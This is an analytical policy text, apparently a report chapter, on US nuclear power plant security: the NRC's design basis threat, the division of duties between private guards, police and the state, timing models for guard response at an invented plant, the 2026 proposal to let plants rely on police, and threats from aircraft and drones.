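Several commenters argued to the NRC that if private guards could not defend nuclear plants against some attackers, the government should take over the job.

The NRC replied that it had no authority to turn private guards into federal employees or demand that the military deploy troops at a plant, and Congress had not chosen to require either. It also thought both ideas unwise, mainly because they would divide command. Company guards answer to the same managers as the control room staff. If federal staff were responsible for security instead, they and the company staff responsible for the reactor might give conflicting orders in an attack.

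This is a real advantage, since a fight near a reactor is also a safety emergency. A guard who locks a door against attackers may also lock out an engineer who needs to reach a cooling pump. But the argument also counts against the NRC's own arrangement, because police or soldiers are supposed to come to the guards' aid in an attack beyond the DBT. Command would then be divided in the middle of the fight, as the NRC wanted to avoid, among people who may never have worked together. Federal guards stationed at the plant could at least practise with the control room every month.

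The NRC accepted that National Guard troops and police had worked well outside the plants, where they caused fewer command problems and commanders could quickly add more. Its objection therefore applies to federal forces inside the plant under a separate chain of command, not to police or soldiers stationed nearby.

Another reason was that the NRC, in a 1976 study for Congress, had concluded that federal guards would be no more effective than private guards with proper training and qualifications. That may well be true if both groups carry the same weapons and face the same attackers. But the reason for moving the duty to the government is that it can use weapons and numbers of guards that a company cannot.

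The NRC seems to have recognised this in its cost estimate. It reckoned that a federal force would need more than 7,000 people, over twice the NRC's own staff at the time, and that the extra cost to the government might well exceed $1 billion a year. One reason for the size was that the new force would presumably have to defend against a greater threat than the existing force did. So the NRC expected the DBT to depend on who employed the guards.

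Past legislative proposals would have had the NRC run the force itself. The NRC objected that it would then be regulating its own security work. This is its best argument, because an agency that inspects its own guards has a reason to overlook their failures. Congress could avoid this conflict by putting another department in charge of the guards, but command would still be divided. The NRC also argued that society should spend its security budget according to risk across all vulnerable industries, without treating nuclear plants separately. That is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't settle whether private guards are enough at the sites where the risk is highest.

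### Cost and the influence of the industry

Other commenters suspected that "reasonably" really meant "affordably". That would have been unlawful, because the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and a federal appeals court had held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what is adequate. The NRC may consider cost only for additional measures above that level. The IAEA, by contrast, explicitly tells governments to weigh cost when they choose the threshold of the operator's duty.

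The NRC denied that cost had played any part. It said it had relied on threat assessments, its long experience and the legal limits that guards face. But it added that it might consider the relative costs of different ways of meeting a requirement when it decided on details of implementation and compliance in the confidential documents and other guidance.

Choosing the cheaper of two equally good fences is reasonable. But outsiders cannot see the same documents, which also contain details of the attackers' weapons. The public therefore has to trust the NRC that cost affects only the method of defence and never the assumed strength of the attacker.

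Public Citizen took up the complaint in its court brief against the rule, arguing that the NRC had not explained how it decided what guards could reasonably do, and that the standard limited protection because of cost. Hall rejected the second claim, finding no basis for it in the record. In her view, the standard reflected practicality, feasibility and the proper division of defence between companies and government. She answered the argument that only cost could limit the size of a guard force by saying that it might not be feasible to maintain the facilities for a private "standing army".

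The NRC has a strong case on missiles, but its critics have the better argument on numbers. Even with unlimited money, a very large guard force could crowd a site and interfere with the plant's operation, and a company might not find enough suitable recruits. But a plant could accommodate many more guards before they got in the way, and within that range it is hard to see what besides cost makes one number reasonable and a slightly larger one unreasonable.

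Companies may also have influenced the NRC's view of what was reasonable. In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC strengthened the DBT in 2003. GAO called the process "generally logical and well-defined" because trained staff had recommended changes after analysing what terrorists had shown they could do. It still recommended that the NRC improve how it changes the DBT.

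Critics drew a harsher conclusion from the audit. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, called the audit "shocking" and said it detailed "the inappropriate influence of the nuclear industry". That is a campaigner's summary, and it fits poorly with GAO's praise for the threat assessment staff's work, though good work by the staff would not rule out pressure at a later stage.

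By its own account, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sought comments from companies as well as government agencies before it issued the 2003 orders. The NRC also says that, during the public comment period on the later rule, it gave drafts of the confidential documents to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, at the institute's request. It gave them to New Jersey and Illinois too, but not to Public Citizen or other critics. According to the NRC, the industry needed the drafts to plan its defences, and the commission neither received nor considered any private comments on the rule.

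Companies have to know what they must defend against, but the private security force standard also makes their opinion unusually valuable. Intelligence agencies can say how many people a terrorist group might send, but the companies that employ the guards know most about what guards can do. They would also have to pay if the guards were required to do more, so a regulator using the standard needs an independent way to check their answers. Force-on-force exercises partly meet this need because they show what guards can achieve in practice. To find the limit, though, the NRC would have to keep adding mock attackers until the guards lost.

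### What the judges accepted

Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the state of New York asked the federal appeals court in San Francisco to overturn the 2007 rule, chiefly because it left out attacks from the air. In 2009 the court refused, two to one. All three judges accepted the private security force standard. Judge Thomas, who dissented in part, called it a "proxy for the division of responsibility between public and private forces" and saw nothing unlawful in using it that way.

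Their approval was limited, because American courts set aside a regulator's decision of this kind only if it is arbitrary, contrary to law or badly at odds with the evidence, and they may not substitute their own judgement. Hall found that the standard elaborated on what the NRC had always done. She also noted that the NRC had deliberately avoided defining the scope of the DBT precisely, to keep its flexibility. The petitioners saw that vagueness as the fault in the rule, but vagueness alone did not make it unlawful.

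The petitioners also argued that the limits of private guards do not reduce the protection the public needs. Hall agreed in substance, but held that the DBT was only one part of that protection. Other federal agencies would prevent most attacks from the air, and measures at the plants would limit the damage from any that succeeded. She relied on a 2004 decision by another appeals court, which held that leaving a risk to other government bodies is not the same as ignoring it. She also considered it important that the NRC was actively coordinating with those bodies.

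In a footnote, Hall narrowed the 1968 *Siegel* decision, which had given regulators very broad freedom to disregard enemy attack and sabotage. That freedom "would not apply today", because the NRC had since made DBTs part of adequate protection and Congress had ordered it to revise them. The 1967 regulation remained in force, but the NRC could no longer treat it as permission to ignore enemy attack and sabotage entirely.

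Thomas disagreed with the majority about the evidence. The NRC had cited its own engineering studies to show that a serious release of radiation was unlikely, but had not mentioned other studies in the record that suggested otherwise. It had not offered to show the judges its studies in private, even in edited form, so they had to accept its account of the findings on trust.

His objection also applies to threats other than aircraft. Once a regulator leaves a credible threat out of the DBT, adequate protection depends on what government agencies and emergency measures can do about it, and a court needs some evidence of that. Hall was satisfied with a record of coordination that included a 2006 tabletop exercise in which officials from four agencies confirmed their responsibilities. She did not have to decide the minimum coordination required, or whether the protection would still be adequate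 if the coordination lapsed.

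## How guards hold out until police or soldiers arrive

Police who have agreed to help a nuclear plant are useful only if they arrive before the attackers have finished. Security engineers therefore compare the time the attackers need with the time the defenders take to respond. This comparison helps explain why American regulators have expected power plants to defeat the DBT without outside help, and why critics object to a June 2026 proposal that would let some plants rely on police alone.

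### Delay and response

The defence starts with detection, by a sensor, a camera or a guard on patrol. Someone then has to assess the alarm, usually by looking at camera pictures, because animals, bad weather and faulty equipment set off alarms too. Meanwhile fences, walls and locked doors delay the attackers, who have to cut, climb or blast their way through. The response force uses that time to get between the attackers and their target and stop them. The defenders win the race if they meet this condition:

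> Delay remaining after detection > time to assess the alarm + time for the response force to get into position

Barriers delay attackers usefully only after someone has detected the attack. A wall that takes an hour to break through gives the guards no extra time if nobody notices the attackers until they are inside.

In the invented country from the earlier sections, suppose the six attackers of the DBT want to wreck the plant's cooling pumps. Their shortest route looks like this:

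| Step | Minutes needed | Minutes left when the step begins | Chance that a sensor detects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 1 | 12 | 90% |
| Open ground | 1 | 11 | No sensor |
| Building wall | 4 | 10 | 80% |
| Steel door | 3 | 6 | No sensor |
| Wrecking the pumps | 3 | 3 | 95% |

The guards need one minute to assess an alarm and four to take up their positions. An alarm at the fence leaves them twelve minutes and an alarm at the wall leaves ten, so either is early enough. The sensor in the pump room is the most reliable of the three, but it leaves only three minutes when the guards need five. A cheap sensor on the steel door would be more useful, since it would leave six. The door is what engineers call the critical detection point, the last place where detection still gives the response force enough time.

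The standard formula for how well a site would do is:

> System effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means the response force gets into position in time, and neutralisation means it then kills, captures or drives off the attackers. At the invented plant, guards fail to interrupt the attack only if the sensors at the fence and the wall both miss it. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, so the probability of interruption is 98%. If the guards win 85% of the fights that follow, the whole system's effectiveness is 0.98 × 0.85, or about 83%.

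That figure comes from multiplying 0.1 by 0.2, which assumes that the two sensors fail independently. An employee who helps the attackers might disable both. If there were a one in ten chance of this, effectiveness would fall to about 75%. Attackers who know the site will also choose the route that suits them best, so engineers have to repeat the calculation for every plausible route and judge the site by the one where effectiveness is lowest.

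### When outside help counts

Suppose the nearest police tactical team needs 30 minutes to assemble and drive to the plant. Even if the fence alarm works, the attackers finish at minute 12 and the police arrive at minute 31. The probability that the police interrupt the attack is zero, so their effectiveness is also zero, however well they fight. Thieves also have to get away, but even if they needed another ten minutes to carry material across the site boundary, they would be gone nine minutes before the police arrived.

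The guards can give the police time to arrive by slowing the attackers down. They are in position at minute 5, when the attackers still have seven minutes of work left. The police arrive in time if the guards can stop all progress for more than 19 minutes. With a delay of only 15 minutes, the attackers finish four minutes before the police arrive.

How much this help is worth depends on the size of the attack. The table compares the six attackers in the DBT with a group of twenty, again with invented figures:

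| | Six attackers | Twenty attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Guards win without help | 85% | 20% |
| Guards lose, but hold out until the police arrive | 5% | 40% |
| Police win if they arrive in time | 90% | 60% |
| Effectiveness without police | 83% | 20% |
| Effectiveness with police | 88% | 43% |

The police raise the chance of defeating the attackers by five percentage points when the guards could probably win alone, and by more than twenty against the larger group. A regulator judging an operator against the DBT can therefore ignore the police without much error. Police arrival time may decide the outcome of attacks beyond the DBT, so checking it matters most for those attacks.

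Police can also help after the attackers have wrecked the pumps. A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after shutdown, but it may take some time to overheat. Suppose it takes 90 minutes at this plant, so that damage begins at minute 102. Engineers could prevent the damage by connecting a portable pump, which takes 25 minutes, but the police must first spend 20 minutes clearing the building. The police must therefore arrive by minute 57, so arriving at minute 31 leaves 26 minutes to spare.

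A response time measured on an ordinary day doesn't reliably predict whether police would meet that deadline, because attackers can obstruct the roads, as the Västberga robbers did. If obstructions added half an hour to the journey, the police would arrive at minute 61, and the engineers would finish four minutes after the fuel began to overheat.

### American attempts to count the police

NRC policy has been that an operator should be able to defend against the DBT without outside help. The nuclear industry wanted the NRC to count police tactical teams in cases like the portable pump, where the teams would make it safe for plant staff to prevent or limit a release of radiation.

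The commissioners who head the NRC took up the idea and asked for recommendations on "providing credit for response by local, State, and Federal law enforcement" (instruction quoted in Hanson, 2020, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-20-0070*). "Credit" means that a plant may count something towards meeting its security requirements. The instruction also covered more of the actions that a plant's own staff could take in an attack, which include using the portable equipment that plants keep for accidents, as Helton, an NRC official, explains.

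The industry proposed a "security bounding time", a period measured from the start of an attack after which a plant could count on outside help. As Sullivan and Helton describe it, the operator would either adopt a default time set by the NRC or calculate a shorter one for its own site by an approved method. It would use that time to decide how much police help it could count on when drawing up its target sets, which are the combinations of equipment that attackers would have to disable to cause a serious release. It would then design its defences around the result.

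At the invented plant, the cooling pumps alone might be a target set if planners don't count on the police. If planners count on both the police and the portable pump, attackers would also have to destroy the portable pump. The guards would have more equipment to protect, but the plant could survive losing part of it.

A bounding time would limit the operator's duty by the length of an attack, much as a DBT limits it by the attackers' strength. The argument for such a limit is that, as a fight goes on, attackers lose people and use up ammunition, and police from farther away have time to arrive. This argument hardly applies to an attack that succeeds in twelve minutes. A bounding time suits long sieges and slow accidents, and an operator would be misapplying it by using it to justify weaker defences against a quick assault.

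In 2019 the NRC's staff recommended a cautious version, in which a generic set of bounding times would guide the choice of scenarios for force-on-force exercises. The staff would keep studying whether plants could change their defences based on help from the police. A year later they sent the commissioners a fuller paper, *Technical Evaluation of the Security Bounding Time Concept* (2021), which the NRC later released with parts blacked out. By then the staff were using the term "reasonable assurance of protection time", which they wanted to define in the NRC's guidance.

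The commissioners disagreed about SECY-20-0070. Svinicki (2020) voted against it in *Chairman Svinicki Comments on SECY-20-0070*, and Hanson approved one part and rejected another. In *Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-20-0070*, Wright (2021) praised the staff for drawing on years of inspections and on what police could do at operating plants. The NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2020 Commission Papers* dates the commission's decision to 6 June 2024, more than three years after the first votes.

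Meanwhile, the NRC had revised one of its security guides around the same idea, a reasonable assurance of protection time, according to Yadav, Christian and colleagues at the Idaho National Laboratory. In January 2025, the NRC proposed to let power plants include police response times in their security plans, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plants May Soon Rely on Local Cops for Security* (2025), a short summary of a federal notice. In all these versions the police support a plant's own armed guards, while the 2026 proposal would also let police replace them.

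### What mock attacks can show

Sensors and barriers are fairly easy to test. An engineer can climb a fence a hundred times and count the alarms, or time a crew cutting through a barrier with a torch. The probability of neutralisation is much harder to measure, because it depends on how people fight. Force-on-force exercises are the closest to a direct test. Federal law requires the NRC to report the result of each evaluation to Congress every year, along with any corrections the operator made. The report must have a classified and an unclassified version, so the public gets an incomplete account.

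Even a complete record of wins and losses would be weak evidence about a single plant's guards, because each plant holds too few exercises. Guards who would lose 60% of real fights still have about a 6% chance of winning three exercises in a row. To be 95% confident that guards would win at least nine fights in ten, a regulator would need to see them win 29 exercises without a loss. At one full exercise a year, that would take 29 years, and most of the guards would retire during that time. The exercises are better at finding particular faults that the operator can then correct, such as a radio that doesn't work in a stairwell or a guard post with a blocked view.

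Mock attacks reveal even less about police or soldiers. If a plant's own guards fight the mock attackers alone, nobody learns how long a tactical team takes to assemble at three in the morning, or whether its officers can find the pump building and tell guards from attackers. The staff's 2019 plan would not have changed this, because using a bounding time to choose scenarios means the exercise assumes police help. A plant could therefore get credit for a team that had never practised the journey.

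A proper test would include an unannounced call to the police and a joint exercise against a force larger than the DBT. Police commanders may not want to take a tactical team away from a city for a day, and the NRC cannot make them. But a call-out alone would take little effort and would measure the response time, which is now a guess.

### The proposal of June 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the NRC to revise its reactor security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". On 26 June 2026 the NRC (2026) published its proposed revision. It covers subjects from drug tests to the storage of used fuel, but the most important changes concern the armed response.

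Under the present rules, a power plant needs at least ten armed responders. The NRC would remove that minimum and let each operator decide how many it needs to defeat the DBT. An operator could also rely partly or entirely on police or other armed responders from outside the site, though relying on them entirely would require the commission's approval in advance. In either case, the operator would have to show, through an analysis of its own site, that the plant still met the NRC's overall objective.

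Ten responders may be too few for a sprawling plant with three reactors and too many for a small reactor buried under concrete. Under the timing condition, if the police arrive 31 minutes after the first alarm, a plant without armed guards needs barriers that hold the attackers for more than 31 minutes after that alarm. The twelve minutes at the invented plant would be far too short. The designer of a new plant can put the reactor below ground behind several heavy doors, or choose a reactor that releases little radiation even if attackers wreck it. The NRC expects the alternatives in its proposal to be available mostly to new designs of this kind, which do not use ordinary water for cooling.

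Relying only partly on outsiders may be the greater risk at existing plants. The NRC mentions advance approval only for operators that rely entirely on outsiders. An operator that kept three responders and counted on the police for the rest would apparently not need approval, although three people might not hold out for half an hour. The NRC says it would check changes at existing plants by inspection, so it might discover a bad plan after the operator had dismissed the guards.

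An operator also has no authority over the police. A police chief might promise a tactical team and then lose half of it to budget cuts, or send it to a shooting across town on the day of the attack. If police officers do the fighting, it is also no longer obvious why the DBT should depend on what private guards can do.

### From core damage to a dose limit

At present, an operator must protect the reactor core against significant damage and the used fuel against sabotage. The NRC proposes a different objective of preventing any release of radioactive material that would expose someone to more than a reference dose. For most existing plants, that dose is 25 rem (250 millisieverts) to a person who stands at the boundary of the plant's exclusion area for two hours. The NRC has long used this figure to judge reactor designs and sites, and its regulation states that the figure does not represent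 an acceptable emergency dose to the public.

The two objectives can lead to different verdicts on the same attack. In the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the reactor's core melted, but the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. The highest dose anyone could have received at the site boundary is usually estimated at about 0.1 rem. If saboteurs caused the same damage today, the defence would fail under the present objective but succeed under the proposed one, even if the dose at the boundary were two hundred times higher.

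The NRC's main reason for the change is that some new reactors have no conventional core, so a rule about core damage makes little sense for them. A dose limit applies to any design and to any source of radiation on the site. The NRC adds that existing plants would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage. This is true, but they could also adopt the new objective and design their defences around the dose limit.

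An operator that chose the dose limit would have to look for "achievable target sets". A target set would count as achievable if the attackers in the DBT could disable it, nobody could repair the situation after the attackers' interference ended and before the release, and the resulting dose would inevitably exceed the limit. The police may determine when the interference ends, and so how much time is left for repairs.

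If the analysis showed that no target set was achievable, even with no guards, alarms or emergency action by staff, the plant would be exempt from the rest of the main rule on physical protection. It would still have to follow some other rules, including those on computer security and staff screening. If the plant needed guards or emergency action to prevent any target set from being achievable, the operator would have to keep those measures but could drop others. A plant that still had achievable target sets would have to meet the whole rule.

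This is a sensible way to avoid paying for guards where attackers could do little harm. But the analysis considers only the attackers in the DBT. Suppose six attackers with twenty kilograms of explosive cannot breach a reactor's concrete shell, but twenty attackers with two hundred kilograms can. The plant might qualify for the exemption and have no armed guards, so the larger group would meet no resistance until outside help arrived. At today's plants, guards hired to defeat the DBT would at least slow such a group down. Anyone granting the exemption would need to ask whether the concrete would hold off attackers beyond the DBT until the police or the army arrived.

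### Drills, alarms and secret plans

The NRC also proposes that guards practise less often. Power plants would hold two tactical response drills a year instead of four, and each member of a shift would take part in a force-on-force exercise once every three years instead of every year. Every plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year. The NRC's reasons are that training programmes are well established, that guards have consistently shown the necessary skills, and that full exercises use more resources than any other part of the programme.

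Evidence of how quickly guards forget their training would make those reasons more convincing. A guard who leaves after two years might never take part in a full mock attack. If less practice reduced the guards' chance of winning from 85% to 80%, the invented plant's effectiveness would fall from 83% to 78%. No exercise programme of this size could detect that change.

The NRC would also stop prescribing clear strips of land beside the fence and a minimum level of lighting, because modern sensors often don't need them. That seems reasonable, since an operator would still have to detect and assess intruders at all times, and a thermal camera may detect more in the dark than a guard can see under a lamp. In several security rules, the NRC would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance". It says the commission decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same thing in practice, and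 that security rules should not aim for zero risk.

Stores of used fuel that stand apart from a working reactor would no longer need to defend against the DBT. The fuel there sits in heavy casks, and sabotage would do less damage. Operators of these stores could instead follow a simpler rule written for such sites.

The NRC would relax its rules on sensitive security information, allowing operators' staff to view it on suitably protected networked computers and discuss it over commercial systems with approved encryption. It argues that the present restrictions are out of step with, among other things, "the design basis threat's focus on threats posed by non-state actors". This is surprising, because in 2007 the NRC said that the design basis threat (DBT) did not focus on who attackers were or who sponsored them. The NRC's new explanation also leaves out the risk that a foreign intelligence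 service could copy a plant's security plan and pass it to a terrorist group, which would then know where the guards stand and how long they take to reach their positions. Encryption and access controls may well be good enough to prevent this, but the NRC would need to judge them against foreign spies as well as terrorists.

### The savings and the objections

The NRC estimates that the whole package would save $561 million over 30 years at a discount rate of 7%, or $1.01 billion at 3%. The industry would receive nearly all of the savings. The annual equivalent is $45 million to $52 million, including savings from changes to drug tests, audits and paperwork.

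These figures suggest that the NRC does not expect many plants to dismiss their guards. Keeping one armed responder on duty day and night takes about five employees. If each employee costs $100,000 a year, keeping ten responders on duty costs a plant $5 million a year, and ten or eleven plants that dismissed them all would account for the entire estimated saving. The United States has more than fifty nuclear power plants. If many of them chose to rely on the police, the savings would be much larger than the estimate, and so would the cost to police forces that had to be ready to replace the guards.

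Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim of the proposed changes is "simply to save reactor owners money". He objects that other priorities could delay police, and that police lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. He also considers it irresponsible to accept an attack that releases more radiation than Three Mile Island did. But he welcomes stricter protection against theft for certain reactor fuels, including a more highly enriched uranium that many small experimental reactors would use.

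Lyman is right about the dose limit, and his doubts about the police are well founded for plants whose barriers hold for only a few minutes. His group is less fair when it says that owners could fire their armed responders and rely solely on local police, because it leaves out the commission's approval and the analysis of the site. The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said the changes would remove unnecessary burdens "without compromising security" (NRC, 2026). Whether that proves true will depend on how strictly the NRC reviews each operator's analysis.

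That makes the NRC's own staff more important, because flexible rules can protect a site better than fixed ones only if the regulator has people who can recognise a bad plan. An inspector needs little expertise to count ten armed responders, but much more to judge whether four responders, a steel door and a police team 30 minutes away are an adequate substitute. Lyman points out that the NRC has recently abolished its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC is losing staff unusually fast, and quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell as saying that those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

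The proposal has not become law. The public comment period closed on 27 July 2026. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave 23 November as the date for a final rule. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which follows the NRC's published plans, listed 12 January 2027 in its 1 September update. The final text may differ from the proposal, and the minimum of ten armed responders stays in force until a final rule takes effect.

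## Aircraft, drones and armies

A nuclear power plant's guards cannot stop an airliner. It covers the last ten kilometres in under a minute, too fast for guards who need five minutes to reach their positions, and their rifles would not stop it even with an hour's warning. After the crash, the operator's staff have to keep the fuel cool in the damaged plant. Guards cannot stop an invading army either. They could often bring down a small drone, but US law generally forbids them to try.

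### Two tracks for airliners

In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) left aircraft out of the design basis threat (DBT) and described a "two-track approach" to aircraft attacks. Other federal bodies would try to prevent an attack, and operators would limit the damage if one succeeded.

The first track excludes missiles at power plants unless the military and other departments decide to put them there. The NRC doubted they would work well, because someone would have to recognise a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire in the short time before impact. The shooting might also harm people living nearby. Most of the prevention the NRC described happens far from any reactor, through reinforced cockpit doors, passenger screening, air marshals and military air patrols. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had strongly advised pilots to avoid the airspace near power plants, but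 the NRC rejected requests for no-fly zones.

There is some evidence that this track protects particular plants as well as aviation in general. In upholding the rule, Judge Hall cited an earlier court's finding that the FAA and the Department of Defense had acted more than once to protect the airspace above nuclear plants from apparently credible threats.

The second track began in February 2002 with an order requiring operators to work out how they would keep the reactor core, the containment building and the spent fuel pool cool after explosions or fire had destroyed a large part of the plant. They could rely on equipment they already had or could readily obtain. Inspectors then found that operators had interpreted the order very differently, so the NRC issued a list of best practices and inspected every plant again in 2005. A further order in June 2006 required additional measures, so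 turning the general instruction into something reasonably consistent took more than four years.

The NRC made these measures a permanent regulation in 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* quotes the main provision, which requires strategies for fighting fires, limiting damage to the fuel and minimising the release of radiation. Operators also need procedures for responding to a warning about a particular aircraft. In 2019 the NRC moved the requirement for these strategies into 10 CFR 50.155, alongside rules based on lessons from the Fukushima accident, in which a tsunami cut off power to a Japanese plant's cooling systems.

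Engineers at the invented plant from the earlier sections have a portable pump because of this regulation. They would use the same pump after an airliner crash, a flood or an attack by twenty people with explosives. Dale Klein, then the NRC's chairman, said in *Statement from Chairman Dale Klein* (2007) that operators had to be able to manage large fires or explosions "no matter what has caused them".

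An operator therefore does not have to defeat attackers beyond the DBT, but it still has to limit the damage they might cause, for instance by preparing for fires. This usefully adds to the IAEA's division of responsibility, because it gives the operator a definite task that inspectors can check even when nobody can say how strong the attackers will be.

### Steel beams and new reactors

In 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, asked the NRC to require a physical shield around each plant. The design, which supporters called "beamhenge", was a ring of steel beams with cables and netting between them. It would stand far enough from the important buildings that an airliner would break up before reaching them. About 820 of the comments on the draft DBT rule supported this or a similar barrier. The NRC refused because it considered the measures it had already ordered sufficient.

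Hall accepted the refusal. She reasoned that guards can fight attackers who arrive in a vehicle, but that an aircraft impact leaves no attackers for them to fight. Aircraft therefore fell outside the DBT, and the NRC did not have to consider passive barriers against them when it wrote the rule.

This is unconvincing as a security argument, whatever its legal merits. The NRC excluded aircraft because active defence needs military weapons, but steel beams are a passive defence that a company can use without weapons. Truck bombs are not so different, because the plant relies on a barrier to stop a driver who intends to die in the explosion, and the NRC has required vehicle barriers since 1994. A better argument against beamhenge would be that it might not work or would cost too much for the protection it gave. The NRC discussed neither point in its published reasons for rejecting it.

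New reactors must meet a stricter standard. The NRC's aircraft impact rule (10 CFR 50.150), published in June 2009, requires the designer to assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft hit the plant. The design must then ensure, with less reliance on action by staff, that the core remains cooled or the containment stays intact, and that the spent fuel remains cooled or its pool holds water. Westinghouse had already proposed lining the concrete shield building of its AP1000 reactor with steel plates, inside and out.

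The word "or" allows a design to lose core cooling as long as the containment survives the impact. The Congressional Research Service points out that Fukushima showed that a containment cannot completely block a release in the most severe circumstances, such as when cooling fails for several hours or more.

Existing plants do not have to meet the rule, which makes economic sense because thickening a wall costs far less at the design stage than at a working reactor. But an airliner could hit a new or an old plant, and people living near an old one depend much more on its staff acting quickly after the crash.

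### A defence that nobody has promised

Critics of the two tracks object that the NRC has used mitigation to make up for a defence that no one has promised to provide. The Department of Defense owns the missiles and aircraft, but the 2007 rule does not commit the department to any particular level of protection for a nuclear plant.

The two tracks are meant to work together, so uncertainty about the first matters. Suppose federal measures stop nine attempts in ten, and staff prevent a serious release after four crashes out of five. One attempt in fifty then causes a serious release. If federal measures stop only half the attempts, that rises to one in ten, even though the plant and its staff perform just as well.

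The chance that mitigation works is also disputed. The NRC's reassuring studies covered only a limited number of plants. Judge Thomas faulted the NRC for not mentioning other studies, including one that found a crash could destroy much of the reactor building and cause a radioactive leak, and another that found even a light aircraft hitting a plant's control building could lead to a meltdown. According to a study by Argonne National Laboratory, a crash that caused a rapid loss of pressure in the secondary cooling system could lead to "serious damage if not total meltdown". Hall noted that such a sequence would require several failures, many of which depend strongly on the individual plant.

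These findings can all be true, since an unlucky impact at a badly arranged plant could cause a meltdown even if most impacts at most plants would not. But the findings make it harder to rely on an average drawn from a few sites.

Spent fuel pools are another weakness because they lie outside the containment. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2005 that terrorists might be able, with difficulty, to drain a pool and start a fire in the fuel's metal cladding. It recommended mixing the hottest fuel with cooler fuel and installing water sprays. The NRC rejected some of the academy's other advice, but by 2007 operators had adopted or were adopting the recommendations on arranging and cooling the fuel. Rearranging fuel is an especially good form of mitigation because it costs little and keeps working if everyone has to leave the building.

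The objection is therefore right about the first track but too harsh about the second. Mitigation would be worth requiring even if the air force were excellent, but it is not evidence that the air force has a plan to defend the plant.

### Who may stop a drone

The NRC's reasoning about aircraft does not fit small drones, because guards may be able to stop one with a net, a radio jammer or a shotgun instead of a missile. In the United States, the main obstacle is the law. A drone counts as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft can be a federal crime. Communications law prohibits private jamming. Even detection carries some legal risk, because capturing and decoding the signals between a drone and its pilot may break wiretapping laws. Cameras, microphones and radar carry less legal risk, although radar needs a radio licence.

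Congress gave the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security exemptions in 2018, and the Department of Energy has a similar power to protect its own nuclear sites. Operators of commercial power plants have no such power.

In December 2025 President Trump signed a defence act that included the SAFER SKIES Act, which allows state and local police to stop drones that pose a credible threat, provided that the police have been trained by federal instructors and use approved equipment. Company guards still may not stop drones. In June 2025 the president had also ordered the FAA to propose a long-delayed rule that would let owners of important sites request restrictions on drone flights overhead. Such a rule would make it easier to prosecute a careless hobbyist, but it would not stop a deliberate attacker.

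Police powers help only if the police are already at the plant with the equipment. A drone that takes off three kilometres away and flies at 60 kilometres an hour arrives in three minutes, while the tactical team in the earlier example needs 30 minutes. The first $250 million that the US government distributed for counter-drone equipment for use in 2026 went to the eleven states hosting World Cup matches and to the region around the capital. That was a reasonable priority for one summer, but it shows that nuclear plants may have to compete with stadiums for the same few trained officers.

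Nuclear plant operators have known about the problem of drones for years. In 2018, Greenpeace activists flew a drone dressed as Superman into the wall of a spent fuel building at Bugey in France to make a point about security. In September 2019, guards at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona reported several drones over the site on two consecutive nights, and no one has publicly identified the pilots. In November 2025, Engie, which operates the Doel plant in Belgium, reported several drones above the site during a wave of sightings at Belgian airports and military bases. None of these incidents damaged a reactor, and reports of drones at night are sometimes mistaken.

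The NRC concluded in 2019 that commercially available drones could not exploit any serious weakness in American plants. It also argued that a drone's camera would show attackers little that they were not already assumed to know under the DBT. A small drone carrying two kilograms of explosive could not break through a thick concrete wall, but it could be aimed at other targets.

Suppose the six attackers in the invented country bring two drones, which might cost a few hundred euros each, and use them to drop grenades whenever a guard leaves cover. If this delays the guards by six minutes, they need eleven minutes after an alarm instead of five. An alarm at the building wall leaves only ten minutes, so it now comes too late. Only the outer fence gives enough warning, so the probability of interruption falls from 98% to 90%, and the effectiveness of the defence from 83% to about 77%. If the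 delay is eight minutes, no alarm is early enough and effectiveness falls to zero.

An attack like this falls between the operator's duties and the state's. The operator must defeat the six attackers but may not jam their drones, and the police, who may jam them, have no duty to station anyone at the plant. The air force's radar and missiles are meant for much larger targets. Hall thought it reasonable to rely on federal agencies for airliners, partly because there are far fewer aircraft than trucks or boats and the government monitors the airspace closely. Neither reason applies to small drones flying just above the trees.

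One remedy would be to let trained guards at the most dangerous sites use approved equipment under federal supervision. A jammer can interfere with airliners' navigation or the plant's own radios, and a guard may fire at a harmless aircraft. These serious risks call for strict training and a limited choice of equipment. If the government prefers to keep the power to itself, it should station someone at the plant who can use it.

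### Zaporizhzhia

On the night of 3 to 4 March 2022, Russian troops attacked the Zaporizhzhia plant in south-eastern Ukraine, the largest nuclear power plant in Europe. Ukraine's National Guard was defending it, so the state was already doing work that other countries leave to private guards. Shells set fire to a training building, and Ukraine reported that three of its soldiers had died. By morning the Russians controlled the site. The attack released no radiation, and Ukrainian staff kept operating the reactors under Russian orders.

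Russia has held the plant ever since. All six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps need electricity. The plant had ten external power lines before the invasion but depended on one by November 2026. When that line fails, diesel generators have to run the cooling systems.

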